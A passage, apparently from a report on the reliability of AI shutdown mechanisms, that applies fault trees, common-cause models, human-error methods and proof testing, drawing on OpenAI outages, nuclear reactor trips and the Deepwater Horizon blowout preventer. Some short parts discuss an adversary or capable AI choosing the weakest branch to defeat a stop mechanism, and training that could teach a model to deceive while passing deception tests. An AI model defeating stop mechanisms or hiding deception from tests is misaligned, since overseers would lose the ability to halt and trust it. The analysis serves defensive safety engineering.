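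Lopsided results like this are common. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that in many past analyses, less than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. But the ranking can change as a company fixes the biggest problems. If missed detection, late decisions and stray copies each had a probability of only 0.1%, the second channel would cut the total from 1.3% to 0.3%.

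### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the inputs are independent. Backup parts often fail together, as two shutdown breakers did at the Salem nuclear power plant in 1983. The simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its backups.

If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, they fail together with probability

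β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 1 in 100 and β = 0, both channels fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared (β = 0.1), both fail together about one time in 1,000. A third channel of the same kind would barely help, because β*p* would still be 1 in 1,000. Making the channels less alike would help more, since that could reduce β.

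Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three parts that each fail one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause common to all three, they fail together one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Their list of common causes includes design flaws, harsh environments and mistakes in installation or maintenance. In one of their examples, workers installed check valves backwards and nobody noticed, because nobody tested them afterwards.

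Industries with long failure records can estimate β by counting how many failures affected several similar parts. IEC 61508 offers a checklist that scores a system's design and operation. Neither method is easy to apply to AI stop channels, which have short records and differ from the equipment the checklist was written for. An analyst can still try a pessimistic value and see how much the total changes. In the invented tree, a β of 10% raises the total with two channels from 16.2% to 16.3%, so refining β would be a poor use of effort until the company has improved detection and decision-making.

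### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how the company's engineers lost control of most of its large computing clusters on 11 December 2024. The company uses Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. In each cluster, a control plane handles administration, and a data plane does the work, such as running AI models. To make the clusters more reliable, engineers had installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements. It caused thousands of machines to send resource-intensive requests to the control planes at the same time, and most of the control planes in the large clusters went down.

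Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but that required access to the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried three workarounds at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking requests to the control planes and giving the control planes more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

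If someone had tried to stop a harmful AI job that afternoon by sending a command through the overloaded control plane, the command would probably have got stuck, just as the one to remove the telemetry service did. The job would not necessarily have stopped by itself either, since the data plane can run largely without the control plane. Many services failed because they could no longer look up how to reach one another, and stored addresses delayed those failures by up to 20 minutes. A harmful job that did not need to contact other services might have kept running for hours.

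A fault tree could have revealed this kind of weakness in advance. Suppose a company has one command that halts a single agent and another that removes every copy of a model. If both go through the control plane, "control plane unavailable" belongs under each of them, even though they look like separate channels. That event alone is then a minimal cut set. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend drawing known dependencies like this into the tree and using β only for shared causes that the tree does not show.

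The disruption lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, or about 0.05% of the year. If one such outage happened every year and stop commands came at random times, it would block at most about one command in 2,000. That is far less than the 17% in the invented tree, but five times the 1 in 10,000 calculated for two independent channels. The true effect could be larger, because an incident that overloads the infrastructure might both create the need for a stop and block the command.

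The outage also reverses the ranking in the invented tree, because OpenAI detected and diagnosed the problem in minutes but took hours to carry out the fix. OpenAI had tried the telemetry service on a test cluster the day before and found no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised emergency access to the control plane "in any circumstances", which would also help stop a job. It also promised to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. This should prevent outages, but it would make a harmful job more likely to keep running if the control plane is lost, so a separate way to stop jobs becomes more important.

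A second outage, on 26 December, shows that backups can also fall short when a system can't switch to them automatically. According to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024), a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre disabled databases that OpenAI had copied around the world. Switching to another region required manual work by the cloud provider, and ChatGPT took more than seven hours to recover fully. A system's coverage is the probability that it recovers after a fault. If a main channel and its backup each fail independently one time in 100, and switching to the backup works 90% of the time, the pair fails about one time in 900. If switching always worked, the pair would fail one time in 10,000.

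### Human error probabilities

Late decisions contribute most to the invented total, so the method needs some way to assign probabilities to human failures. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a method called SPAR-H. As *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* explains, it treats failures of diagnosis separately from failures of action, and adjusts a base probability to fit the circumstances. NRC guidance divides the work into five steps:

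1. Classify the task as diagnosis, action or both.
2. Rate the conditions that affect performance.
3. Multiply the base probability by a factor for each condition.
4. Adjust the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Apply a minimum value, so that good conditions cannot produce an implausibly low probability.

An online summary, *SPAR-H*, gives the base probabilities of failure as 1% for diagnosis, which includes choosing a response, and 0.1% for carrying out a known procedure. The conditions that adjust these probabilities include available time, stress, complexity and experience. If an assessor judged that time pressure made a diagnosis failure five times as likely and that stress doubled the result, the probability would rise from 1% to 10%, the figure for late decisions in the invented tree. These two multipliers are also invented.

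The fourth step matters when a company relies on a second person to catch a mistake. If two managers each decide too late 10% of the time, and their delays are independent, both will be late 1% of the time. But they may be waiting for the same information. If the second manager is late half the time when the first is, both will be late 5% of the time.

A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. These steps match the human part of a stop chain well, especially when a developer has to contact a cloud company. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluated the method for the NRC, it asked experts how to estimate the chance that operators need more time than they have. Both the time required and the time available are uncertain, so each needs a probability distribution.

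For a stop mechanism, an analyst could set a time limit and estimate how long people take to decide. Suppose the median is 12 minutes and one decision in ten takes more than 30. If decision times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), people would miss a 15-minute limit 38% of the time but a one-hour limit only about 1% of the time. Measured times from drills and incidents would be much better evidence than a general table of human errors.

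Such tables also describe people who are trying to do the right thing. A manager who understands the danger but delays a shutdown for commercial reasons has not made a diagnosis error, and none of the multipliers is designed for that case. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts usually leave out "errors of commission", in which people take a wrong action, because there are too many of them and their probabilities are hard to assess. The company would therefore have to separately estimate the probability that a manager is unwilling to order a shutdown, or its figure for late decisions will probably be too low.

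### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Every input to a fault tree is uncertain. A failure rate may come from a small sample, or from equipment that differs from the equipment being analyzed. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that the error from this mismatch can be much larger than the sampling error.

Analysts usually handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

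Analysts often use a lognormal distribution with an error factor. An error factor of 3 means that there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the median and three times the median. Giving all four inputs of the invented tree an error factor of 3, and treating the original percentages as medians, has the following effect:

| How the errors in the inputs are related | Middle 90% of results |
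|---|---|
| Independent | about 10% to 37% |
| All inputs too high or too low together | about 6% to 46% |

With independent errors, the average result is 21%. This is higher than the original 17% because a lognormal input can rise further above its median than it can fall below it.

Choosing between the two rows takes judgment. If one optimistic team supplied all four estimates, the errors are likely to go in the same direction, so the wider range is more appropriate. Independent errors partly cancel out, so assuming independence without evidence makes the answer look more certain than it is. The simulation also assumes that the tree's structure is correct, so running it more times cannot account for a cause that nobody thought of.

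### Adapting the method to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees alone are a poor fit for modern AI. Probabilistic risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, and fault trees are one of its main tools. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. AI systems also change when developers retrain them, and they can fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree.

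Their framework makes three changes. First, assessors look for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect, rather than starting with a list of familiar accidents. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from both the system's mistakes and the things it does well.

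Next, assessors trace each hazard step by step to the harm it could cause in society, including how that harm could spread or grow. An ordinary fault tree for a stop mechanism ends at the event "the job is still running". This method would go on to trace what the job does after that, which helps in setting the time limit.

The third change is that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Standard scales with reference examples help different assessors use the bands consistently. In the invented tree, an assessor might say only that missed detection, late decisions and stray copies each have a probability between 1% and 10%, and that command failure is between 0.1% and 1%. The total probability of failure would then be between 3% and 28%. This range is less precise than 17%, but it is probably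 a fairer summary of what a company would know before running any drills.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That makes sense for surveying all the risks of an AI system, but an assessment of one stop mechanism can go deeper. The mechanism's servers, networks and power switches are ordinary equipment, which engineers can analyse with a standard fault tree. The broad bands are more useful for the parts that depend on how the model behaves, such as a monitor that has to detect when something is wrong.

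### Missing branches, and STPA as an alternative

Leaving a cause out from under an OR gate makes the calculated probability too low. The invented tree, for example, has no branch for a job that stops and then restarts, which could happen if scheduling software automatically restarts jobs that end unexpectedly. If 5% of otherwise successful stops were followed by a restart, the total probability of failure would be 21%.

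Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps. It looks for dangerous interactions among people, organisations and machines, including those in which every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. First, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Second, they map who controls what and what information each controller receives. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out why that might happen.

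The third stage uses a standard set of questions about how a control action can be unsafe: nobody takes it, somebody takes it when it causes harm, or its timing or duration is wrong. Mylius applied these questions to an imaginary AI company whose security team can shut down an internal AI agent. The team might fail to order a shutdown during a data theft, order one when no theft has occurred (a spurious trip), order it too late, or keep the system off longer than necessary.

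In his analysis of the late shutdown, a team detects the problem but gives in to pressure to finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. A fault tree could include all of this under "late decision", but an analyst who thinks mainly about broken equipment might leave it out. A reader can also find remedies in his analysis, such as giving the security team more authority, that can't be found from the 10% figure alone.

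In response to the objection that STPA takes too much work, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Fixing them beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is a judgment about past incidents, and the trial concerned the reliability of online services.

A more serious limitation here is that STPA does not produce a probability. Mylius replies that expert judgment about possible causes may be more suitable than calculation when data are scarce and the consequences are severe. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but someone deciding whether to rely on a stop mechanism still needs to know roughly how often it will fail. STPA can supply branches that the fault tree lacks, and the fault tree can show which of them matter most, though neither method can prove that the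 list of causes is complete.

### The lack of failure data

Nuclear engineers faced a similar argument about numbers in the 1970s. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined WASH-1400 for the NRC and reported in 1978. The group could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. But it considered the basic method sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely.

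AI developers have much less to work with than the nuclear industry had. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which gives the personal views of a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. The review points out that engineers in established industries usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of what causes accidents, while AI developers mainly have benchmarks. The author knew of no major developer that had published an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions.

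The review also argues that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If a developer trains a model to pass a test for deception, the model may learn to behave honestly, or it may learn to deceive without failing the test. The probability of missed detection in a fault tree could therefore rise while the test results improve. An old estimate of that probability would then be misleading even if the monitor had not changed.

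The author's main concern is the chance that superintelligent AI causes human extinction, an event with no track record. The reliability of a stop mechanism is easier to estimate because companies can measure, without waiting for a disaster, how often commands fail, how long people take to decide and how often an inventory misses a running copy.

Rough inputs can also be enough to choose between improvements, though they don't make the 17% estimate reliable. In the invented tree, command failures would have to be ten times as common as assumed before they mattered as much as late decisions. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that the contributions of different events in fault trees often differ by orders of magnitude, so ranking them doesn't require precise data.

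An unwelcome result can also lead an organisation to abandon quantitative analysis. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. This discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. An AI company that calculated a 17% chance of failure might be tempted to do the same, even though the calculation would also have shown that it should work on decisions first.

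### An opponent who chooses the weakest path

Random failure rates do not account for an opponent, who may look for the weakest branch of the tree. In the invented example, a copy is running elsewhere in 2% of cases. If an opponent tried to cause this and succeeded half the time, the total probability of failure would rise from 17% to 58%, even though the equipment and staff were as reliable as before.

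AND gates also offer less protection against an opponent, who may be able to use what they learned in getting past one safeguard to defeat its backup. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would then give a far too low estimate of the chance that both fail.

The tree's structure is still useful against an opponent. Each minimal cut set lists everything an opponent would have to achieve, and a set with only one member deserves attention even if its random failure rate is very low. However, the probabilities have to come from tests by people trying to defeat the safeguard. A company could calculate the same tree twice, once with random failure rates and once with the success rates of a capable opponent. It should report both results, because averaging them would require knowing how often an opponent will be involved.

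## The record of shutdown systems in other industries

Nuclear reactors and offshore oil wells depend on emergency shutdown equipment that engineers have tested and used for decades. Engineers in both industries calculated how reliable the equipment would be, and later events tested those calculations.

### How a reactor trip works

A reactor trip, also called a scram, stops the nuclear chain reaction by inserting neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. Sensors track conditions such as pressure and water level. When a reading crosses a limit, relays pass a signal to circuit breakers. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, electricity flowing through two breakers held the rods above the core. If either breaker opened, the rods lost power and fell in.

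A reactor trip, or rapid shutdown, can succeed even if some control rods fail to insert. According to the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), inserting about 20% of the rods would probably keep the pressure within acceptable limits, and inserting half almost certainly would. The risk therefore comes almost entirely from a common cause that stops most of the rods from moving, rather than from individual rods sticking for unrelated reasons.

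In their first five years of operation, reactors averaged about ten disturbances a year that required a trip, such as a turbine cutting out. The NRC staff judged that about six of the ten could have had serious consequences if the control rods had stayed out. Pressure could rise high enough to threaten the reactor vessel, and the core could start to melt if nobody reduced the power within a few minutes.

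### One record, two very different estimates

In the 1970s, American regulators and the nuclear industry disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail. At 50% confidence, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, put the probability at 1 in 333,000 per demand, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff put it at 1 in 9,100. At 95% confidence, the figures were 1 in 77,000 and 1 in 3,300. Even EPRI's 95% figure was more than eight times lower than the staff's 50% figure.

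EPRI's model assumed that every demand has the same small chance of failure, and EPRI counted about 110,000 demands without a failure. The staff's model assumed instead that faults arise at a steady rate and stay hidden until the next test or demand. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for half a month on average, so the PFD is the yearly failure rate divided by 24. The staff counted one failure in nearly 700 reactor-years. At 50% confidence, one observed failure counts as 1.68, because a process that averages 1.68 failures has an even chance of producing no more than one. The PFD is then 1.68/(700 × 24), or about 1 in 10,000, close to the published figure.

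They also disagreed about which events and reactors to count. Starting from EPRI's estimate and changing one choice at a time, using the published counts, gives the following:

| Change, added to those above it | PFD at 50% confidence |
|---|---|
| EPRI's published estimate | 1 in 333,000 |
| Correct an error of a factor of two that the NRC staff found | 1 in 159,000 |
| Count a failure at the Kahl reactor in Germany | 1 in 66,000 |
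| Leave out about 75,000 trips on naval reactors | 1 in 21,000 |
| Adopt the staff's model and its 700 reactor-years | 1 in 9,100 |

More than one choice accounts for the gap. The staff left out the naval trips because outsiders could not check the classified data and because the staff thought EPRI had misinterpreted them.

The argument about Kahl matters more for other kinds of safeguard. Workers there had replaced all the relays in the reactor's trip system, and the new relays passed their test before the reactor restarted. About two weeks later, a routine test found that all of them had failed. The manufacturer had moved production to a new plant, where workers did not heat the relays' protective coating for long enough. During operation, warmth from the relays' coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together. The design was fail-safe, so a loss of power should have opened the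 contacts and tripped the reactor, but the stuck contacts could not open. The same fault turned up in partial form at a reactor in Minnesota before it began operating.

EPRI left Kahl out because the manufacturer had since corrected the process. The NRC staff replied with the example of a system that has ten possible causes of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years. A failure will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but fixing its cause reduces the failure rate by only 10%, because the other nine causes remain. EPRI's approach would be reasonable for a system with one or two weaknesses, but nobody knew how many the trip systems had.

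The industry had a broader objection. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article in *Nuclear Safety*, argued that the cautious models predicted significantly more events than had occurred, and that trip failure was an insignificant part of total accident risk even under those models.

The staff's own estimate changed by less than a factor of two between 1973 and 1978. In 1973 they calculated 1 in 14,500 from two failures in about 1,600 reactor-years, including naval reactors. By 1978 they had dropped the naval data and a failure at a military production reactor.

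For new reactors, the staff assumed a PFD of about 1 in 33,000, to allow for improvements. With six serious demands a year, that meant one dangerous trip failure in about 5,000 reactor-years, roughly 200 times the target of one in a million. The staff calculated that demonstrating a PFD of one in a million with 95% confidence would take 250,000 reactor-years without a failure. The formula above gives half that number, but even that would have taken the world's roughly 150 nuclear power plants at the time more than 800 years.

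### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, operators at Salem's first reactor tripped it by hand during a startup, at 20% power. The protection system had also sent an automatic signal, but neither breaker had responded. According to an NRC account, investigators concentrated on why the operators had needed to trip the reactor and missed the failure of the breakers. The plant restarted with both breakers defective, although, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, evidence of the failure was available in the control room's indicators and computer data.

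Three days later, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent another trip signal. Again, neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and this time investigators discovered both this failure and the earlier one. In each breaker, the latch was sticking in the part that should have responded to the automatic signal. The NRC blamed excessive wear from improper maintenance and fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

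Salem had a warning in August 1982, when one of the breakers on its second reactor failed to open during a routine test with the reactor at 82% power. According to the NRC, a coil in the breaker's trip mechanism was binding. Workers replaced the coil, tested the breaker and put it back in service. In another breaker failure at the same reactor, dirt or corrosion had jammed the mechanism because the breaker moved too rarely to clean itself. Repairing one breaker did not protect the others from the same problem.

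Salem fits the NRC staff's estimate much better than EPRI's. At ten trips and twelve tests a year, 900 reactor-years contain about 20,000 demands, which would produce an average of 0.06 failures at a PFD of 1 in 333,000. There had now been at least two, at Kahl and Salem. Under the staff's model, one failure in 900 reactor-years gives a PFD of about 1 in 13,000. Adding Salem as a single failure makes it 1 in 8,000, and adding its two failed trips separately makes it 1 in 5,900. Counting Salem once is probably better, since both trips failed for the same reason, but counting both trips is defensible if the aim is to estimate how often a reactor would fail to trip when needed.

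NUREG-1000, an NRC task force's report on the wider implications of the Salem incident, called it a common-cause failure due to poor maintenance and management. The report's main remedy for reactors of this make was a second trip system of a different design. At an NRC meeting on the report, W. Kerr asked how that remedy matched the problem. He also found no convincing evaluation of how reliable the existing systems were, or of how reliable the NRC wanted them to be. A second system would protect against a sticking breaker whatever the cause, which is a good argument for the remedy, but the people who had neglected the first system would also maintain the second.

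### Estimates from pooled component data

Whole trip systems fail too rarely to support precise estimates. About 50 reactors made by Westinghouse, Salem's manufacturer, were operating in the United States between 1984 and 1995, for a total of roughly 600 reactor-years. Even if none had failed to trip, the 95% upper bound from the staff's formula would still have been 1 in 4,800.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory estimated the reliability of reactor shutdown systems from failures of their parts. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, divided the Westinghouse system into segments, such as the instrument channels and the trip breakers, and calculated its reliability with a fault tree. The failure data came from an industry database and from reports that plants had filed with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companion studies covered the other American manufacturers.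 The researchers reviewed about 7,000 events for General Electric reactors and about 2,400 for Combustion Engineering reactors, recording what had failed, how it had failed and how the failure was noticed. They also separated common-cause failures from failures of single components, and used each plant's trip history to count how often the equipment had been called on to work.

This gives much better estimates for individual parts. A failure rate based on one failure has a 90% confidence interval whose ends differ by a factor of about 90. With 100 failures, the factor is 1.4. Estimates for the trip as a whole improve less, because its reliability depends mainly on how often similar parts fail together. If each of two breakers fails once in 1,000 demands, and 5% of those failures disable both, shared causes account for 98% of double failures. An analyst could know the 1 in 1,000 almost exactly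 and still be badly wrong about the pair, because the 5% comes from far fewer events. In 1978, the NRC staff gave little weight to the industry's fault trees because many of them left out common causes or included them in arbitrary ways.

The Westinghouse study's operating data also begin ten months after Salem, so they exclude the two failed trips that reveal most about these breakers. Starting a record after a major failure usually makes the equipment look more reliable. Analysts can justify the later date if the repairs and new maintenance rules removed the problem, but that raises the same dispute as Kahl.

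### How a blowout preventer works

Drillers use the weight of a heavy fluid to keep oil and gas out of a well. If oil or gas starts to push in, which is called a kick, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well. In deep water, it sits on the seabed. Some of its valves close around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of scissors. Its two blades are meant to cut through the pipe and seal the well.

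Crews test blowout preventers regularly, and they nearly always pass. *JIP study on BOP reliability 2004-2006* (Sattler and Gallander, 2010) summarised an industry study of almost 90,000 component tests on seabed preventers at 238 wells in the Gulf of Mexico. Only 62 tests found a failure, or about one in 1,450. The control system failed most often, but because it had backups, none of its failures would have prevented a crew from controlling the well. Sattler and Gallander concluded that preventers had become more reliable since earlier studies.

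The study counted only failures that appeared after a preventer was installed and passed its first test on the well. That is the right choice for estimating how a preventer performs in service, but it makes the pass rate depend on how thorough the first test was. Performance varied much more between rigs than between the companies that ran them, so an industry average may be a poor guide to any particular rig. Sattler and Gallander attributed this variation mainly to the staff on each rig.

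### Five failures in eleven emergencies

Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian risk-assessment company, searched a blowout database for incidents at deepwater wells off North America and in the North Sea from 1980 onwards. It found 11 cases in which a crew had lost control of a well and used the blowout preventer. The preventer stopped the flow in six and failed in five, a failure rate of 45%.

With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 17% to 77%. Even 17% is far above the 1% implied by DNV's own fault tree, which gave a preventer with one blind shear ram a reliability of 99%. If that figure were correct for these 11 emergencies, and they were independent, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1 in 23 million.

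Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010), written for the American offshore regulator, checked the count against the same database. Midé found ten cases, of which it classed five as failures and five as successes. But its descriptions support that label for only one of the five supposed successes:

| What happened | Cases | Midé's classification |
|---|---|---|
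| The preventer failed to stop the flow | 5 | Failed (one with a question mark) |
| The crew closed the well with the preventer | 1 | Did not fail |
| The crew did not use the preventer | 2 | Did not fail |
| The crew had already removed the preventer | 1 | Did not fail |
| The crew diverted the flow instead | 1 | Did not fail |

Only six of the ten cases seem to have tested a preventer, and it failed in five. The interval for the failure rate, given five failures in six cases, is 36% to 99.6%. Midé used DNV's figures in its calculations, reasoning that DNV might understand the incidents better. Both counts include five failures, but the number of successes is uncertain.

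The five failures had little in common with those that routine tests are designed to detect. In one, the ram lacked the power to cut the pipe. In another, an explosion had cut the hydraulic lines. One set of rams closed without affecting the flow, and another closed after gas had risen past it. In the doubtful case, someone drilling mounting holes in a control panel accidentally touched the button that disconnects the rig from the preventer.

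Treating 45% as a PFD is seriously flawed because the database contains blowouts and may omit successes in which a crew closed the preventer on a kick and nothing else happened. A 99% reliable device would produce five failures in 500 demands, and 500 demands are plausible. Midé's figures include 5,611 wells in water more than 100 metres deep, so there would have been more than 500 demands if one well in ten had a kick that required the preventer. A preventer may therefore be very reliable against ordinary kicks and unreliable once a well is flowing out of control. The two failure rates would describe different kinds of demand, and the blind shear ram was built for the second kind.

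Midé also tried to reconcile DNV's model with history. The model predicted one uncontrolled blowout for every 8,534 wells drilled with a comparable preventer, but the real rate was five in 15,800, or one in 3,160. Midé lowered three of DNV's assumptions, including the success rate of an acoustic backup signal (from 75% to 25%), and the model then predicted one in 3,265. This gave Midé some confidence in the new values, but it is weak evidence for them because many other combinations of three adjustments would have matched a single number, and the model already used the five failures as an input.

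### Why the tests were too easy

A routine pressure test shows that a ram closes and holds pressure. It does not require the ram to cut a pipe, which would destroy the pipe, or to close against a violent flow. West Engineering Services, a company that specialises in preventers, examined whether 14 new rigs could cut their pipe. According to OE Digital's *Macondo*, West found only three that could do so at their maximum rated depth. Seven of the others had never been checked, so three of the seven rigs with evidence could cut their pipe. Drill pipe had become stronger and heavier, and deep water makes it harder to cut.

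The pipe also has thick joints that a blind shear ram can hardly ever cut, and these can make up almost 10% of its length. A preventer with one such ram could therefore have a PFD of nearly 10% even if every part worked perfectly. Passing 90,000 pressure tests would not lower that figure, but adding a second ram would, if it were far enough from the first that both could not meet the same joint. In DNV's fault tree, the second ram raised reliability only from 99% to 99.32%.

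The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had one blind shear ram to cut the pipe and seal the well. Consultants working for the preventer's manufacturer warned in 2000 that a valve with no backup accounted for 56% of the device's likelihood of failure. In June 2003, wind and currents pushed the rig off position, and the ram worked when the crew disconnected from the well, but the well was not blowing out at the time. When an independent company inspected the preventer in 2005, it skipped 72 of more than 250 checks, mostly because the device was on the seabed. One of the skipped checks was whether the ram could cut pipe and seal a well in deep water.

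On 20 April 2010, the well being drilled by the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out. Eleven workers died, and about 172 million gallons of oil flowed into the Gulf. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes several hidden faults in the blowout preventer. It had two identical control pods, each able to trigger the blind shear ram automatically if the rig lost contact with the well. Faulty wiring had drained a battery in one pod, disabling the pod. A different wiring fault in the other pod made two coils in a valve oppose each other. By luck, another dead battery had left one of those coils without power, so the other could open the valve.

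The Board concluded that the ram probably closed that night but could not seal the well because pressure had already bent the drill pipe out of position. The blades punctured the pipe instead of cutting through it. The backup pod worked only because two faults cancelled each other out, and the shutdown still failed for a reason unrelated to either pod. The Board blamed poor management and inadequate testing, and warned that other rigs could have the same weaknesses.

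### Applying the record to AI

The best reason to expect similar trouble with AI stop mechanisms is that these hidden faults had causes as ordinary as a new batch of parts, a worn latch and crossed wires. Software has close equivalents, such as an expired password or a removed permission, and either could disable several stop commands at once. The 1982 test also suggests that when one channel of an AI stop mechanism fails a test, engineers should inspect the others for the same fault before putting the first one back in service.

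The first failure of Salem's automatic shutdown system went unnoticed because operators successfully shut the reactor down manually. An AI company could miss a similar failure when an engineer stops a runaway job by hand, so someone should check afterward whether the automatic monitor raised an alarm and whether its own stop command would have worked.

Tests probably predict performance better for reactors than for oil wells because a reactor emergency is less likely to disable the safeguard. The NRC staff thought an ordinary disturbance had a negligible chance of making a trip fail, because designers had built and tested the equipment for worse conditions. A blowout, by contrast, can bend the pipe, cut the hydraulic lines and push gas past the rams. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 was more like a blowout, because the overload also blocked the command engineers would have used to stop it.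 Before applying a test result to an emergency, an assessor should therefore consider how the emergency could affect the stop mechanism and try to reproduce that in the test.

The reactor figures also make a useful benchmark. Regulators could justify a PFD of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for shutdown systems with standard equipment, monthly tests and years of design review. A developer who claims better than 1 in 10,000 for a new AI stop mechanism should have to explain why it would outperform a reactor's. The preventers' 45% is much less suitable because it comes from few cases in a selective database.

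The reactor figures are not suitable for use in an AI fault tree. The NRC staff pooled reactors from different makers because their trip systems were broadly alike, and excluded research and military reactors partly because many had one-off designs. By that standard, most AI stop mechanisms are one-offs, because each developer has its own infrastructure and keeps changing it. Another company's record may therefore describe a different mechanism. The Idaho researchers could draw on thousands of failure reports because American plants had been filing them for years. AI developers would need to report failed and successful stops in a common format before anyone could do a similar analysis of their mechanisms.

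The reactor and blowout preventer records also include no cases in which an adversary tried to defeat the system, so they provide no estimate of how often a capable AI system or an attacker would defeat a stop mechanism.

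## Testing safeguards that are hardly ever used

A fault in equipment that runs all day usually shows up quickly, because something stops working. But a shutdown valve that stands open for years can rust in place without anyone noticing, and the access credentials for a stop command can expire unnoticed too. Engineers look for these latent failures with proof tests, which operate the safeguard at regular intervals so that they can repair any faults before it is needed.

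### How the PFD grows between tests

Suppose that latent failures arise at a constant rate λ and that each proof test reveals all of them. Just after a test and any repair, the PFD is zero. After a time *t* it is close to λ*t*, as long as λ*t* is small, so it climbs in almost a straight line until the next test, at time τ, and then drops back to zero. An emergency can arrive at any point along the line, so the useful figure is the line's average height:

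average PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ*t* d*t* = λτ/2

If a stop mechanism develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.1 × 1/2, or 1 in 20. Monthly tests reduce this to 1 in 240, and weekly tests to about 1 in 1,040.

The tests also help estimate λ. If 12 monthly tests find two faults, λ is about two a year and the average PFD is 2/24, or 8%. The share of tests that failed is twice as high, at 17%, because each test comes at the end of an interval, when a fault has had the most time to appear.

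A software stop command can break when engineers change the systems around it. If a company makes 500 infrastructure changes a year, and one in 5,000 breaks the command, λ is again 0.1 a year. Unlike the owner of a valve, the company can test the command straight after every change. That would leave mainly the faults that appear with time, such as expired credentials.

The formula assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen take this to mean that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every dangerous hidden failure without causing new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, but sometimes close enough to reality.

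### Faults that the test cannot reach

The coverage of a proof test, *c*, is the share of the latent failure rate that the test can reveal. The remaining faults stay hidden until a real demand or a complete overhaul. If overhauls take place at a longer interval *T*, the formula becomes:

average PFD ≈ *c*λτ/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*/2

Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a component that fails once in a million hours, with a yearly test that reveals 80% of failures and an overhaul every ten years. Its average probability of failure on demand is about 1.2%, compared with 0.44% if the yearly test revealed every failure. The 20% of failures that the test misses account for 71% of the 1.2%.

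More frequent testing makes this imbalance worse. The table uses the earlier example of a mechanism with one hidden fault in ten years, and assumes 90% coverage and an overhaul every five years.

| Test interval | PFD from faults the test can reveal | PFD from the other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Monthly | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Weekly | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
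| Daily | 0.01% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

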